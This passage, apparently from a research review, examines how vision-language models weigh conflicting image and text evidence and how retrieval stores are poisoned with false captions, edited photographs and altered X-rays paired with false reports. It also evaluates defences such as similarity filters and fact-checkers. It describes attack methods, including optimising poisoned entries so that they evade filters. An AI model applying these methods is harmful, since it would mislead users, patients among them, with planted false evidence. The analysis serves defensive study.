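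Unrelated text lowered the score almost as much as false place names did, and lowered it more for five of the models. But it isn't a neutral control, because the instructions for generating it asked for a different language or script, and Thai lettering on a street in Ohio is itself a geographical clue.

Li, Liu and colleagues also counted how often a model placed the photograph within 50 km of the false location. The rate ranged from 6.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 20.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, every model's guesses moved towards the false location, but for some models fewer than half of the guesses did. A false sign evidently leaves many guesses roughly where they were and moves a minority very far.

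These rates may be less precise than they appear. The paper gives 1,732 scenes as their basis, but the percentages for the four image sources match whole numbers of scenes only if the sources contributed 188, 185, 181 and 160 scenes, 714 in total. The rates also vary greatly by source, from 1.1% to 14.9% on Google Street View and from 14.1% to 36.2% on a collection of web photographs.

Two of the models also had to judge whether the text and scene conflicted. The figures are the share of altered scenes in which they reported a conflict.

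| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the evidence, judge consistency and give the location | 14.2% | 32.8% |
| Give the location after a warning about conflicts | 49.0% | 19.3% |
| Judge only whether the text fits the scene | 35.2% | 13.9% |

GPT-4o mini did better on the first task and Gemini on the other two, so each model's detection rate depends on the task. Detecting conflicts also did little to improve the answers. The warning more than tripled Gemini's detection rate, but its location score fell from 38.3 to 37.3. GPT-4o mini's location score rose from 15.1 to 18.7 even though it reported fewer conflicts.

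### The case for a general preference for text

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, argue that vision-language models have "blind faith in text". For each of 5,500 questions about images, they had GPT-4o write one description supporting the right answer and another supporting a wrong one. They put a one-sentence warning before each description that it might contain errors.

Ten models each answered first from the image alone and from the text alone, then from both together. For cases where the first two answers differed and the text was false, the table shows how often each model gave the text's answer rather than the image's when it had both.

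| Model | Everyday photographs | Documents | Mathematics | Website brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 9.6% | 3.2% | 29.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 27.1% | 18.0% | 49.0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 82.7% | 47.7% | 77.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7B | 29.2% | 37.4% | 70.2% | 3.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7B | 85.5% | 87.8% | 84.2% | 59.2% |

LLaVA-NeXT is the clearest example of "blind faith" in text. On everyday photographs, it gave the text's answer 86.3% of the time when the text was true and 85.5% when it was false, so the text's accuracy made little difference. Larger versions followed false text less often, though the 34B model still did so in 67.6% of cases.

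Models do not consistently favor text over images. They followed the text more often than the image in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and task, and the same model could behave very differently on two tasks. Claude Haiku, for example, followed false text in most cases involving everyday photographs but rarely when identifying a website's brand.

Deng and colleagues suggest that the cause is training data, because models see far more text on its own than text with images. With $N$ text-only examples and $M$ examples with images, their upper bounds on a model's error include these terms:

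$$\text{text only: }\frac{M}{N+M}\,\varepsilon\qquad\qquad\text{with images: }\frac{N}{N+M}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how badly learning from one kind of data carries over to the other. If 90% of the examples are text-only, the weight on $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 for text and 0.9 for images. This is a reason to expect more errors on images, but a bound on errors doesn't determine which source a model follows when both are present. It also doesn't explain why, on CLASH, Qwen2-VL followed images and captions about equally while the next two generations of Qwen models mostly followed images.

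*Render Before Reading* (2026) reports tests in which text and an image gave conflicting instructions. All six models followed the text more often, by a factor of 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 300 for Kimi-K2.6. But obeying an instruction is different from accepting a factual claim, and developers may have good reasons to make models ignore commands in images.

### The case against it

*How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) tested four models on pictures with false captions, asking sometimes what the picture showed and sometimes what the caption said. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when asked about the caption, often naming what was in the picture instead. Deng and colleagues had asked only about images, so their test could not have detected this error.

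Qwen2.5-VL's preference varied by dataset. It reported the picture's content correctly for 91.7% of the photographs in Pascal VOC but only 34.5% of those in CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. Preferences also varied in *Grounding on Request* (2026), where all three models favoured text on one benchmark and both Qwen models favoured images on two others.

Models from the same families can favor the image in one test and the text in another. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models an image and a conflicting text without CLASH's option to report the conflict.

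| Model family | CLASH: image / text | Pan and colleagues: image / text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 75.4% / 23.0% | 33.5% / 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 71.4% / 18.3% | 32.7% / 55.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 77.0% / 14.2% | 47.3% / 42.2% |

The two tests use different pictures, texts and instructions, so comparing them cannot identify the cause, but it does show that neither set of figures describes a permanent trait of these models.

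### Strength of evidence and weight

Studies disagree partly because they count how often a model follows each source without measuring how clear each source is. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the clarity of both sources in *When Modalities Conflict*. In their pictures, a coloured square could be large and plain or small and partly hidden. The text could name a colour or describe it indirectly, for example as the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings.

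They measured a model's uncertainty from each source alone by its entropy, which is close to zero when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and rises as the probability spreads. With $H_t$ for the text and $H_v$ for the image, the relative uncertainty is

$$\Delta H=\frac{2(H_t-H_v)}{H_t+H_v}$$

Negative values of $\Delta H$ mean that the model is more certain of the text. In all six models tested, the probability of following the text fell steadily as $\Delta H$ rose. The models differed in the value of $\Delta H$ at which they were equally likely to follow either source. For the Qwen models it was below zero, so the text had to be clearly easier than the image for them to follow both equally often. For the LLaVA models it was near or above zero.

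Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, turned this into a formula that predicts individual answers. Let $s$ be the logarithm of the odds of the text's answer over the image's answer. Then

$$s=\beta_T e_T+\beta_V e_V+\pi_0$$

The starting preference $\pi_0$ comes from asking the question without the image or the text. Adding only the text shifts the log-odds by $e_T$, and adding only the image shifts them by $e_V$. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ allow for a bias towards one source.

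Suppose a model has no initial bias about the colour of the Alder chair's seat. The false caption gives 3 points of evidence for "white", and the photograph gives 2 points for "green". The model weights text at 0.6 and images at 1.

| Photograph | Caption's contribution | Photograph's contribution | Total | Chance of "white" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 1.8 | −2.0 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Blurred | 1.8 | −1.0 | 0.8 | 69% |

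Blurring the photograph changes the likelier answer even though the model still gives images more weight.

Barua and colleagues fitted the weights using examples with at most one damaged source, then predicted the results when both were damaged. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation for three of the four main models and 69% for Gemma 3. A rule that followed the more confident source predicted the results much less well, so the models seem to blend evidence from both sources. The weights also worked when the researchers blacked out parts of the images instead of blurring them and used less relevant texts instead of scrambled ones.

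With undamaged inputs, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image for every model and dataset. This is unsurprising, since the text states the answer and the model has to infer it from the image. Qwen3.5 gave text about two-thirds of the weight it gave images, so the two contributed almost equally on documents, where the text's evidence was 1.44 times as strong. On real-world scenes, where the ratio was 2.88, the text contributed nearly twice as much as the image.

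This explains much of the apparent disagreement between the earlier studies. A model can follow text most of the time without being biased towards it, because captions are clearer than pictures. An attacker's caption that directly states the wrong colour has this advantage. However, the formula covers only the choice between two answers, so it can't predict when a model will report the conflict, as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually did on CLASH.

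### Image quality, the type of question and the prompt

A modest loss of image quality can sharply reduce how often a model believes an image over conflicting text. Pan and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL on images blurred at three levels. At the strongest blur, the model still answered 65.1% of questions correctly from the image alone, down from 85.4%. When conflicting text was present, it gave the image's answer for only 3.2%, down from 47.3%. An image can therefore contain enough evidence for a correct answer and still have almost no influence beside a false caption. Testing a generator on poor photographs without captions would not reveal this weakness.

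Whether damage to the image or to the text shifts a model's preference more depends on the type of question. Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, made one source harder to read and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the other. One test paired a picture of a written arithmetic problem with the text of a different problem, and damaging the text had the larger effect on five of six open models. In the other test, a chart and a report gave different answers to the same question, and damaging the chart had the larger effect on all six, as well as on GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash.

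The chart test is more like a poisoned entry, because both sources answer the same question. The reversal remained when the researchers replaced the charts with pictures of tables, so it does not depend on bars and axes. They also adjusted for how much each kind of damage lowered accuracy on its own. But the two tests differ in too many ways to identify which feature of the task causes the reversal.

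Deng and colleagues found that input order also matters, with Phi-3.5 following the text more often when it came before the image. Changing the instruction from "focus on the text" to "focus on the image" had less effect, lowering Qwen2-VL's average preference for text from 16.8% to 14.2%.

Ghosh and colleagues found that a neutrally worded prompt reduced the difference between text and image damage on arithmetic almost to zero for Qwen2.5-VL, but left the overall pattern intact in the other models they compared.

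### What happens inside the model

A model may follow a false caption even when it has processed the picture. Hua and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input. After the early layers, the probes could recover both the picture's label and the caption's label with high accuracy. By the final layers, other probes could detect almost perfectly whether the two matched. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) similarly reports that visual information was present even when answers followed the model's prior expectations.

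So the model often contains the information needed to report a conflict but doesn't use it. A probe can detect information that has no influence on the answer. These pictures and captions were also very simple, so the result may not extend to subtle changes in a medical report.

Hua and colleagues found that the answer could be predicted from how strongly each source organised the model's final-layer vectors. They grouped the vectors into clusters and measured how well the clusters matched the pictures' labels and the captions' labels. The difference between the two matches correlated at 0.94 with accuracy on the source the question asked about. Zhang, Wang and colleagues observed that when neither source has a clear advantage, the preferred answer can change repeatedly from layer to layer.

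Some of this control lies in attention heads, the components that determine how much each part of the input affects the processing of the others. When Hua and colleagues multiplied the output of one head in Qwen2.5-VL by ten, the model's accuracy in reporting the picture's content on CIFAR-10 rose from 34.5% to 47.5%, but its accuracy in reporting the caption on Pascal VOC fell from 86.0% to 55.0%. Amplifying a different head, which promotes whichever source the question asks about, raised both accuracies above their original levels, to 44.5% and 92.3%.

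Pan and colleagues looked for heads that can shift the answer in either direction:

1. Run the model on the image alone, on the text alone, and on the conflicting pair.
2. In the third run, replace one head's output with its output from the image-only run, and measure how far the answer moves towards the image.
3. Repeat with the output from the text-only run, and measure the movement towards the text.
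4. Keep the heads that have a substantial effect both ways.

Ten examples were enough to find these heads. To favour the image, Pan and colleagues add a constant $c$ to the heads' attention scores for image tokens and subtract it from their scores for text tokens. Because attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, this multiplies the image's weight relative to the text's by $e^{2c}$, or about 2.7 when $c=0.5$. Reversing the signs favours the text. Adjusting these heads also worked on benchmarks that were not used to find them. The method needs no retraining, but it requires access to the model's internals.

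The operator must also decide in advance which source to trust. A hospital might reasonably trust the X-ray over the report, which would help against a false report attached to a genuine scan. But favoring images would make the system more vulnerable to an altered image, such as the rooster with the wrong number of toes.

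## What false image or text evidence does to answers

A generator can compare a false caption with a true photograph only if it receives both. Ha and colleagues found that false captions attached to true photographs had almost no effect on answers. Edemacu and Shokri found a large effect on questions from the same datasets, probably because their generator received the captions and Ha and colleagues' did not. In medical tests, false reports also harmed answers, and altered X-rays served mainly to get those reports retrieved. In systems that pass only images to the generator, edited photographs changed most answers without any false text.

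### False captions on true photographs

Ha and colleagues ran their control on 125 questions from MultimodalQA. For each question, they stored a second copy of the true photograph with a caption supporting a wrong answer. The generator received one entry, without reranking. The system retrieved the planted entry for 54 questions (43.2%), answered 75 correctly (60.0%) and gave the attacker's answer to six (4.8%).

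These counts imply that the generator sometimes answered correctly when the planted entry was its only evidence. It answered 71 questions without that entry. Even if it got all 71 right, it must have given four other correct answers with the planted entry. It is unlikely to have got all 71 right, so the true number is probably much higher than four.

Ha and colleagues describe a generator that receives whole entries. Their pipeline closely follows the one in *MLLM Is a Strong Reranker* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), with almost the same wording for the reranker's question, the same two datasets and the same scoring rules. In that earlier pipeline, however, only the reranker receives captions, and the template for writing answers contains just the retrieved images and the question.

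Captions helped the reranker in the earlier system find the needed images. On WebQA, a dataset of questions about web images and text, a reranker trained with captions put 79.7% of the needed images in its top two, compared with 54.5% for one trained without them. The captions could therefore be important to the pipeline without directly influencing the answer.

If the generator used by Ha and colleagues also received only images, the planted entry gave it the same evidence as the genuine one. The retriever would not have distinguished them either, because it compares the question only with the image. Two copies of a photograph get the same score, which may be why the system returned the planted copy for slightly under half of the questions.

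On this reading, the control suggests that the original attack worked mainly because of its pictures, although Liang and colleagues describe it as misleading mainly through text. That attack used generated pictures that matched the captions, and it succeeded for 22.4% of questions. The control doesn't test whether false captions can persuade a generator.

### False captions that the generator reads

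In *Hidden in the Metadata* (March 2026), Edemacu and Shokri tested false captions on a system that passes both captions and images to the generator. They kept every photograph unchanged and planted one false caption per question, written by GPT-4.1 mini. In one example, a user asks what style of earrings the singer P. Susheela is wearing. The false caption describes stud earrings, and the system gives that as its answer.

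The experiments used 230 MultimodalQA questions, with one retrieved entry each, and 2,511 WebQA questions, with two each. The table gives results for two of the four retrievers, with LLaVA as the generator. Arrows show the change from the clean store to the poisoned one.

| Dataset and retriever | Genuine evidence retrieved | False caption retrieved | Accuracy | Answer appears in the false caption |
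|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA, CLIP | 96.5% → 57.4% | 40.4% | 59.6% → 41.3% | 40.1% |
| MultimodalQA, SigLIP | 15.2% → 1.3% | 86.5% | 37.8% → 11.3% | 73.3% |
| WebQA, CLIP | 66.1% → 52.8% | 89.1% | 38.3% → 7.9% | 52.4% |
| WebQA, SigLIP | 15.7% → 14.3% | 11.4% | 34.0% → 29.5% | 24.2% |

With CLIP on MultimodalQA, the system retrieved false captions 40.4% of the time, close to the 43.2% in the control by Ha and colleagues. But this time the answers changed, and LLaVA got 42 fewer right. At its normal accuracy, LLaVA would have correctly answered about 55 of the 93 questions for which it received false captions, so the captions apparently made it miss roughly three-quarters of the 55.

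The two studies used different captions, retrieval scores and rules for counting success, so this is not a controlled comparison. Ha and colleagues kept only questions that their generators had missed without retrieval, which should have made their control more vulnerable. A cleaner test would give one generator the same planted entry twice, once with its caption and once without.

On WebQA, false captions did more than displace genuine evidence. The share of questions for which CLIP retrieved at least one genuine entry fell by 13.3 points, but accuracy fell by 30.4 points. Some of the difference may come from questions that need several sources, which Chen and colleagues estimate make up 44% of WebQA's image questions. Losing one of two needed pictures would not lower the retrieval figure. The rest of the difference probably comes from questions where LLaVA still had the genuine entry but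 based its answer on the false caption.

The success rates in the last column are less reliable than the accuracy figures. Edemacu and Shokri count a success whenever the generator's answer appears in the false caption, even if the system never retrieved that caption. With SigLIP on WebQA, they counted about twice as many successes as retrievals. A short answer can match a word in the caption by chance, which may help explain why success rates were higher with BLIP-2, the other generator, than with LLaVA in all eight comparisons.

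The percentages for MultimodalQA also match whole numbers of questions out of 202, not 230. The success rate therefore seems to leave out 28 questions, perhaps because they had no suitable false caption. With CLIP and BLIP-2, this gives 101 successes from only 93 retrieved captions.

The highest success rate, 91.6%, came from BLIP-2 with SigLIP on MultimodalQA. Before the attack, SigLIP had found the genuine entry for only 15.2% of those questions, so the false captions rarely had to compete with it. With the other three retrievers, the highest rate on this dataset was 53.0%.

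### X-rays that get false reports retrieved

Yang and colleagues' attack pairs an altered image, which gets the entry retrieved, with a report that contains the misinformation. Their attacker doesn't know the questions in advance, so they group similar images from a sample of the store and move each planted image towards the centre of a group. In one case study, this raised the share of queries with a planted image in the top five results from 0.01% to 5%.

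Their two control runs support this division. Performance recovered when they restored either the original report or the original image. The altered pixels did little harm without the false report, and the system retrieved the false report less often without the altered pixels. Retrieving another patient's accurate report evidently did little harm either, perhaps because so many chest X-rays are alike.

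Yang and colleagues presented the attack at ACL in July 2026. They tested five models on two chest X-ray datasets, IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR, and on three sets of tissue images. They report an average loss of 8.78% compared with a clean store when poisoned entries made up less than 1% of each store.

That figure appears to be in percentage points. Across their main results, scores fall by an average of about 9 points from a clean score of 58, a relative loss of roughly 16%. Most of the scores are corrected for guessing, which doubles the apparent loss on true-or-false questions. The average loss was 13.6 points for classifying tissue images, but between 6 and 9 points for true-or-false questions, multiple-choice questions and writing reports.

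The next table converts the true-or-false results on IU-Xray to ordinary accuracy. The poisoned-store figures are averages for two retrievers, CLIP and BGE-VL.

| Model | No retrieval | Clean store | Poisoned store | Poisoned entry retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 94.8% | 89.6% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5 | 94.1% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.1% | 86.3% | 84.0% | 83.3% |
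| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% or less | 76.6% | 71.3% | 60.3% |
| LLaVA-Med | 57.3% | 86.3% | 78.0% | 64.0% |

With a poisoned entry, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini scored within three points of their accuracy without retrieval on these questions, so the false report mostly cancelled the benefit of retrieval for them. Claude and LLaVA-Med still did better with a poisoned entry than without retrieval. These comparisons are approximate because the last column covers only some of the questions.

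The damage was greater on other tasks. GPT-5's score on multiple-choice questions about MIMIC-CXR, corrected for guessing, fell from 74.7% without retrieval to 44.4% when the system retrieved a poisoned entry. On CRC100k, a set of bowel tissue images, its score fell from 45.4% to zero, which is no better than guessing. The text stored with a tissue image may be little more than a label, in which case a false label would directly supply a wrong answer.

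Some results are also noisy. On MHIST, another set of tissue images, Gemini averaged 11.0% with the poisoned store and 3.1% with the clean one, but the attack is unlikely to have improved its diagnoses.

### Plain errors and ambiguous ones

Yang and colleagues choose ambiguous falsehoods because they expect a generator with medical knowledge to correct obvious ones, which conflict with both the image and what the generator learned in training.

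The log-odds formula of Barua and colleagues shows why this could work. Suppose, using an invented figure, that the retrieved report adds 3 to the log-odds of whatever diagnosis it names. The patient's X-ray and the model's training determine the starting log-odds of that diagnosis over the correct one.

| False diagnosis | Log-odds before the report | Log-odds after the report | Chance that the model gives it |
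|---|---|---|---|
| A disease that does not fit the X-ray | −7 | −4 | 2% |
| A disease that looks similar on an X-ray | −1 | 2 | 88% |

The report is equally persuasive in both cases. It changes the answer only when the model was already close to undecided.

The experiments do not test this explanation directly. Yang and colleagues compare their attack with LIAR, which uses text generated by an optimisation procedure rather than text written with an obvious medical error. To test the role of ambiguity, they would need to plant plainly false reports with the same altered images and count how often each model corrected them.

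Ambiguity also limits what the attacker can achieve. If a false report describes a large build-up of fluid around the lung as moderate, the answer to "Is there any fluid?" is still yes. Accuracy on such questions would not reflect the change, even though the false description could delay urgent treatment, so the true-or-false results may understate the clinical harm.

### Edited photographs with no false text

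In *Vis-Poison* (August 2026), Liang and colleagues put the false claim in an edited photograph and give the generator only the top-ranked image.

The ranges below show how often the system both retrieved the poisoned image and gave the attacker's answer, with 30,000 everyday photographs in the retrieval store. They cover six generators and several captioning models or retrievers.

| How the system searches | COCO photographs | Flickr30k photographs |
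|---|---|---|
| Captions written by a model | 40.2–58.9% | 47.1–65.4% |
| Images directly | 45.6–61.2% | 48.1–63.9% |

The retrieval stage accounts for more of this variation than the choice of generator. The system retrieved 79.8% of the poisoned images from the COCO store with captions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 57.2% with captions by Llama 4 Scout. A captioning model that makes a subject easier to find also makes edited pictures of it easier to find. When the system searched captions of COCO photographs, the highest end-to-end rates for the six generators were within four points of each other.

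In 180 cases where the poisoned image ranked first, giving the generator the top three images instead of one lowered the attacker's success rate only slightly, from 70.6% to 63.1%.

The type of edit made a large difference to how often the generators gave the attacker's answer. The table shows the average rate across the six generators when they received the poisoned image directly.

| Edit | Example | Attacker's answer |
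|---|---|---|
| Colour | A pub's red downspouts become black | 86.9% |
| Replacement | Rembrandt holds a sword instead of a book | 83.0% |
| Sign | A sign in Bourbon Street has different words | 78.6% |
| Surface | The spiral on an insect's back becomes a star | 76.3% |
| Person | Three medallists have facial hair instead of two | 74.0% |
| Shape | A bird's tail becomes shorter than its body | 59.2% |
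| Scene | Lights shine on an arch from above instead of below | 58.7% |
| Count | A coin has an even number of stars instead of an odd number | 58.0% |
| Layout | A station clock moves from the centre to the far left | 53.9% |

Liang and colleagues suggest that generators recognise colour changes and replacements easily, while counts and layouts need more precise reasoning. If so, some attacks fail because the generator misreads the image, not because it is robust to false evidence. For example, a generator may miss the false answer on an edited coin because it miscounts the stars, as it would on a genuine coin. Better vision could then make these attacks more effective.

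### Evidence that conflicts with the model's own knowledge

False evidence may contradict something a model learned in training, such as the fact that Rembrandt holds a book in his *Self-Portrait as the Apostle Paul*. The last column of the next table gives Liang and colleagues' override rate for these conflicts, which covers only the questions that a generator answered correctly without an image.

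| Generator | Correct without an image | Correct with the genuine image | Attacker's answer, all questions | Attacker's answer, questions it had right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.1% | 86.0% | 69.5% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 70.1% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.9% | 87.1% | 69.6% | 61.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.3% | 75.6% | 68.7% | 59.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45.0% | 86.1% | 73.1% | 65.1% |
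| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 54.0% | 82.9% | 68.1% | 62.4% |
| Average | 49.3% | 83.6% | 69.8% | 62.4% |

Prior knowledge gave only modest protection. Judging from the averages, a poisoned image led generators to give the attacker's answer to about 77% of the questions they had missed without an image, compared with 62.4% of those they had answered correctly. GPT-5.4 answered the most questions correctly without an image, but poisoned images overrode its correct answers more often than those of four of the other five models.

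The override rate may reflect instruction-following rather than poor judgement, because the prompt tells the generator to answer from the retrieved image. Operators also want new evidence to override outdated knowledge. A fuller test would include accurate images that contradict outdated answers, and check whether the generator can change its answer for those images but keep it for poisoned ones.

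Attacks worked better on difficult questions. On average, generators gave the attacker's answer for 76.4% of the questions that both screening models had missed, compared with 63.3% of those that both had answered correctly. Liang and colleagues infer that poisoned images have more influence when the generator knows less.

Some of that difference may be unrelated to the image. The coin question has only two possible answers, odd and even. A generator that gets it wrong without an image has already given the attacker's answer, so a poisoned image only has to leave that answer unchanged, while a genuine image would have to reverse it. This may also help explain why, among the questions that a generator missed without an image, poisoned images misled it more often than genuine ones corrected it in the difficult group, but less often in the easy group.

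False text can also override correct answers. When SigLIP retrieved from a clean store, LLaVA answered 37.8% of Edemacu and Shokri's MultimodalQA questions correctly but received the genuine evidence for only 15.2%. It therefore answered at least 22.6% correctly without that evidence, through prior knowledge, guesses or help from other entries. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 11.3%, so it lost at least half of the correct answers it had given without the evidence.

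According to Edemacu and Shokri, the attack paired each false caption with its unaltered photograph. LLaVA therefore received the right picture much more often than it had from the clean store, yet its accuracy fell. The false captions evidently hurt accuracy more than the right pictures helped.

These results limit the claim that models correct plain errors. Generators often accept edits such as a sword in Rembrandt's hand, which is no more ambiguous than a wrong diagnosis. In the medical tests, however, the generator also has the patient's own X-ray, and the retrieved report describes a similar but different case. In *Vis-Poison*, the edited picture is the only evidence about the subject.

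### What the question needs and what the generator receives

The four sets of results are compatible once the comparison includes the evidence that reaches the generator.

| Test | False part | Evidence the generator receives | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues, control | Caption | Apparently only the true photograph | Attacker's answer for 4.8% of questions |
| Edemacu and Shokri, CLIP and LLaVA on MultimodalQA | Caption | Photograph and caption | Accuracy down 18.3 points |
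| Yang and colleagues | Report | Planted X-ray or tissue image with its report, and the user's own image | Scores down about 9 points on average |
| Liang and colleagues | Photograph | Edited photograph only | Attacker's answer for 69.8% of questions, if retrieved |

The sizes of these effects are not directly comparable. Liang and colleagues' result covers only cases in which the generator received the poisoned image, while the others include questions for which the system retrieved no false evidence. The falsehoods also differ in how directly they answer the question. A caption that names the style of the earrings states an answer, while an imperceptible change to an X-ray contains no diagnosis.

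The same log-odds formula shows how much the choice of fields could matter for the Alder chair. As before, a false caption adds 1.8 to the log-odds of "white", and a true photograph of the green seat subtracts 2.0. Suppose an edited photograph of a white seat adds 2.0, a true caption naming the colour subtracts 1.8, and the model's prior knowledge of the chair subtracts 0.5.

| Evidence given to the generator | Total | Chance of "white" |
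|---|---|---|
| True photograph, false caption withheld | −2.5 | 8% |
| True photograph and false caption | −0.7 | 33% |
| Edited photograph, no caption | 1.5 | 82% |
| Edited photograph and true caption that names the colour | −0.3 | 43% |

Withholding captions protects this shop against false text but leaves it more exposed to edited photographs. Passing the captions has the opposite effect, provided the genuine ones mention the relevant detail. A caption that a model writes from the edited photograph would not help, because it would either omit the colour or describe the seat as white.

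## Detecting contradictory pairs and limiting their effect

The simplest defence is to reject entries whose image and text have low similarity to each other. In published tests, this filter usually caught few or no poisoned entries. Stronger checks work against particular attacks, but researchers have tested only some of them against attackers who knew about the check. Operators therefore also need ways to limit the harm from entries that get through.

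### The similarity filter

To set up the filter, the operator computes the cosine similarity between image and text for entries known to be genuine, chooses a cut-off that 5% of their scores fall below, and rejects any entry that scores under it. People who build large training sets use similar filters to remove captions unrelated to their pictures. The filter takes little compute, but it assumes that poisoned pairs match less well than genuine ones.

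Attackers can break that assumption by optimising the pair to raise the similarity that the filter measures, as one term of the CMCI objective does. They can also plant an image and a text that support the same false claim, such as the white dress and its caption, so there is no mismatch to detect.

Ha and colleagues calibrated their filter on more than 50,000 genuine entries, and it caught nothing from any of their four attacks. This is worse than chance, since a filter that rejected 5% of entries at random would catch about six of the 125 entries planted for single questions and would miss them all only about 0.2% of the time.

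They also tried a detector that looks for text that a language model finds improbable, or for images that produce a very different response after they are blurred or lose colour detail. At the same false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 10.4% of cases in the basic attack, 7.2% in the optimised version, and 3.2% and 4.0% in the two attacks on all questions. The last two rates must be percentages of questions, not of planted entries, because those attacks plant only five entries and one entry.

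In Edemacu and Shokri's attack, the attacker discards false captions that match the photograph poorly. They found that the similarity scores of false and genuine captions overlapped heavily for all four retrievers. They give no detection rate, but because of this overlap, a similarity cut-off that removed most false captions would also remove many genuine ones.

The filter did better against the medical attack by Yang and colleagues. They tested seven defences on IU-Xray with CLIP and measured how often a search still returned a poisoned entry. The table shows four of the defences.

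| Defence | In first place | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 60.7% | 75.9% |
| Remove pairs with low within-pair similarity | 29.9% | 50.8% | 57.9% |
| Remove results with unusually high scores | 25.2% | 58.9% | 70.4% |
| Remove improbable text | 30.7% | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Remove unusual or repetitive clusters of text | 33.3% | 61.8% | 75.9% |

Of the filters that Yang and colleagues applied before the search, the similarity filter cut top-five retrieval success by 18 points, or nearly a quarter. They describe retrieval success as largely unchanged under the filters, which is fair for first place but not for the top five. Their attack moves each image towards a group of other X-rays without trying to keep it close to its own report, which may explain why the similarity filter caught some pairs. An attacker who knew about the filter could also optimise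 for similarity between each image and its report.

Some filters slightly increased the attack's success, probably by removing genuine entries that had outranked the poisoned ones.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a store has 50,000 entries, five of them poisoned, and the filter catches all five. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it also rejects about 2,500 of the 49,995 good entries. In general, if $p$ is the poisoned share of the store, $t$ the share of poisoned entries that the filter catches and $f$ its false-positive rate, then

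$$\text{poisoned share of rejected entries}=\frac{t\,p}{t\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

Here, about one in 500 rejected entries (0.2%) is poisoned. If the filter deletes entries automatically, the shop may lose its only evidence about hundreds of products. If staff instead spend one minute reviewing each rejected entry, they need about 42 hours. For half of the rejected entries to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%.

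Screening only new submissions is much more practical. A shop that receives 200 entries a week would have about ten false alarms to review. But this doesn't find malicious entries that are already stored, and the filter still has to recognise the attack.

### Entailment checks and model judges

Zuo and colleagues recommend using an entailment check to drop contradictory pairs, but they did not test it. An entailment model could in principle distinguish "effusion" from "no effusion", even though the negation barely changes cosine similarity.

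The operator would still have to decide what to do with neutral pairs. A photograph of the Alder chair doesn't show its price, designer or country of manufacture. If the rule requires the image to entail every part of the text, it will reject many legitimate catalogue entries. If the rule rejects only contradictions, it protects only facts that the image shows, so an attacker can lie about the price instead of the colour.

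A vision-language model could act as the judge, but the choice of model matters a lot. GPT-5 flagged most of the simple contradictions in CLASH, while GPT-4.1 Mini flagged few. A reranker may be a poor choice, because the standard Qwen3-VL reranker handled negation badly. The judge can examine each entry just once, when it arrives, so the operator may be able to use a stronger model than would be practical for every search.

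The closest test against an informed attacker comes from Shereen and colleagues, who optimised images against the model that judged relevance. Those images nearly always passed the relevance check. Keeping the judge model's identity secret can help against altered pixels, as it did for two of their three models. Secrecy would help less against false text, because an attacker could draft many captions and submit only those that several public models accept.

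Edemacu and Shokri suggest checking regions of an image separately. For the Alder, such a check would compare the seat with the word "white" instead of the whole photograph with the whole caption. This could expose a single wrong word among many correct ones. It would need more computation per entry and would still accept the white dress.

### Forgery detection and fact-checking

If the image and text agree, a check has to look for signs of editing or compare the claim with an outside source. Liang and colleagues tried both on 180 of their edited photographs. TruFor, an image forgery detector, blocked seven (3.89%). Its average score was 0.11, far below the default threshold of 0.5.

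For the other check, GPT-5.4 wrote a caption for each edited photograph. One tool then searched the caption for hidden instructions, and Qwen3.6-Plus checked the caption's claims against the web. Together they blocked 41 of the 180 captions (22.78%). The attackers had not used either check while making the images, so the low blocking rates do not depend on deliberate evasion. It is hard to tell whether a stricter setting would be useful without knowing how many genuine photographs it would block.

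The same text check blocked every sample from *PoisonedEye*, which plants instructions in the text, and many from the attack by Ha and colleagues, which puts the false claim in the caption. It did much worse on edited photographs, because their captions rarely mention the altered detail and so the false claim often doesn't reach the fact-checker.

Checking the system's final answer would avoid this problem, since the answer has to state that detail. But it would require a web search for every question and work only for public facts. The shop's own page might be the only one on the web that mentions the colour of the Alder's seat.

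### Defences in the retriever

Rewording each question before the search could help if an attacker had tailored a malicious entry to one wording. It made little difference against the false captions used by Edemacu and Shokri. With CLIP and LLaVA on MultimodalQA, the system retrieved a false caption for 40.9% of questions, compared with 40.4% without rewording, and attack success fell from 40.1% to 37.6%. A reworded question keeps its meaning, so its embedding stays close to that of a caption about the same subject.

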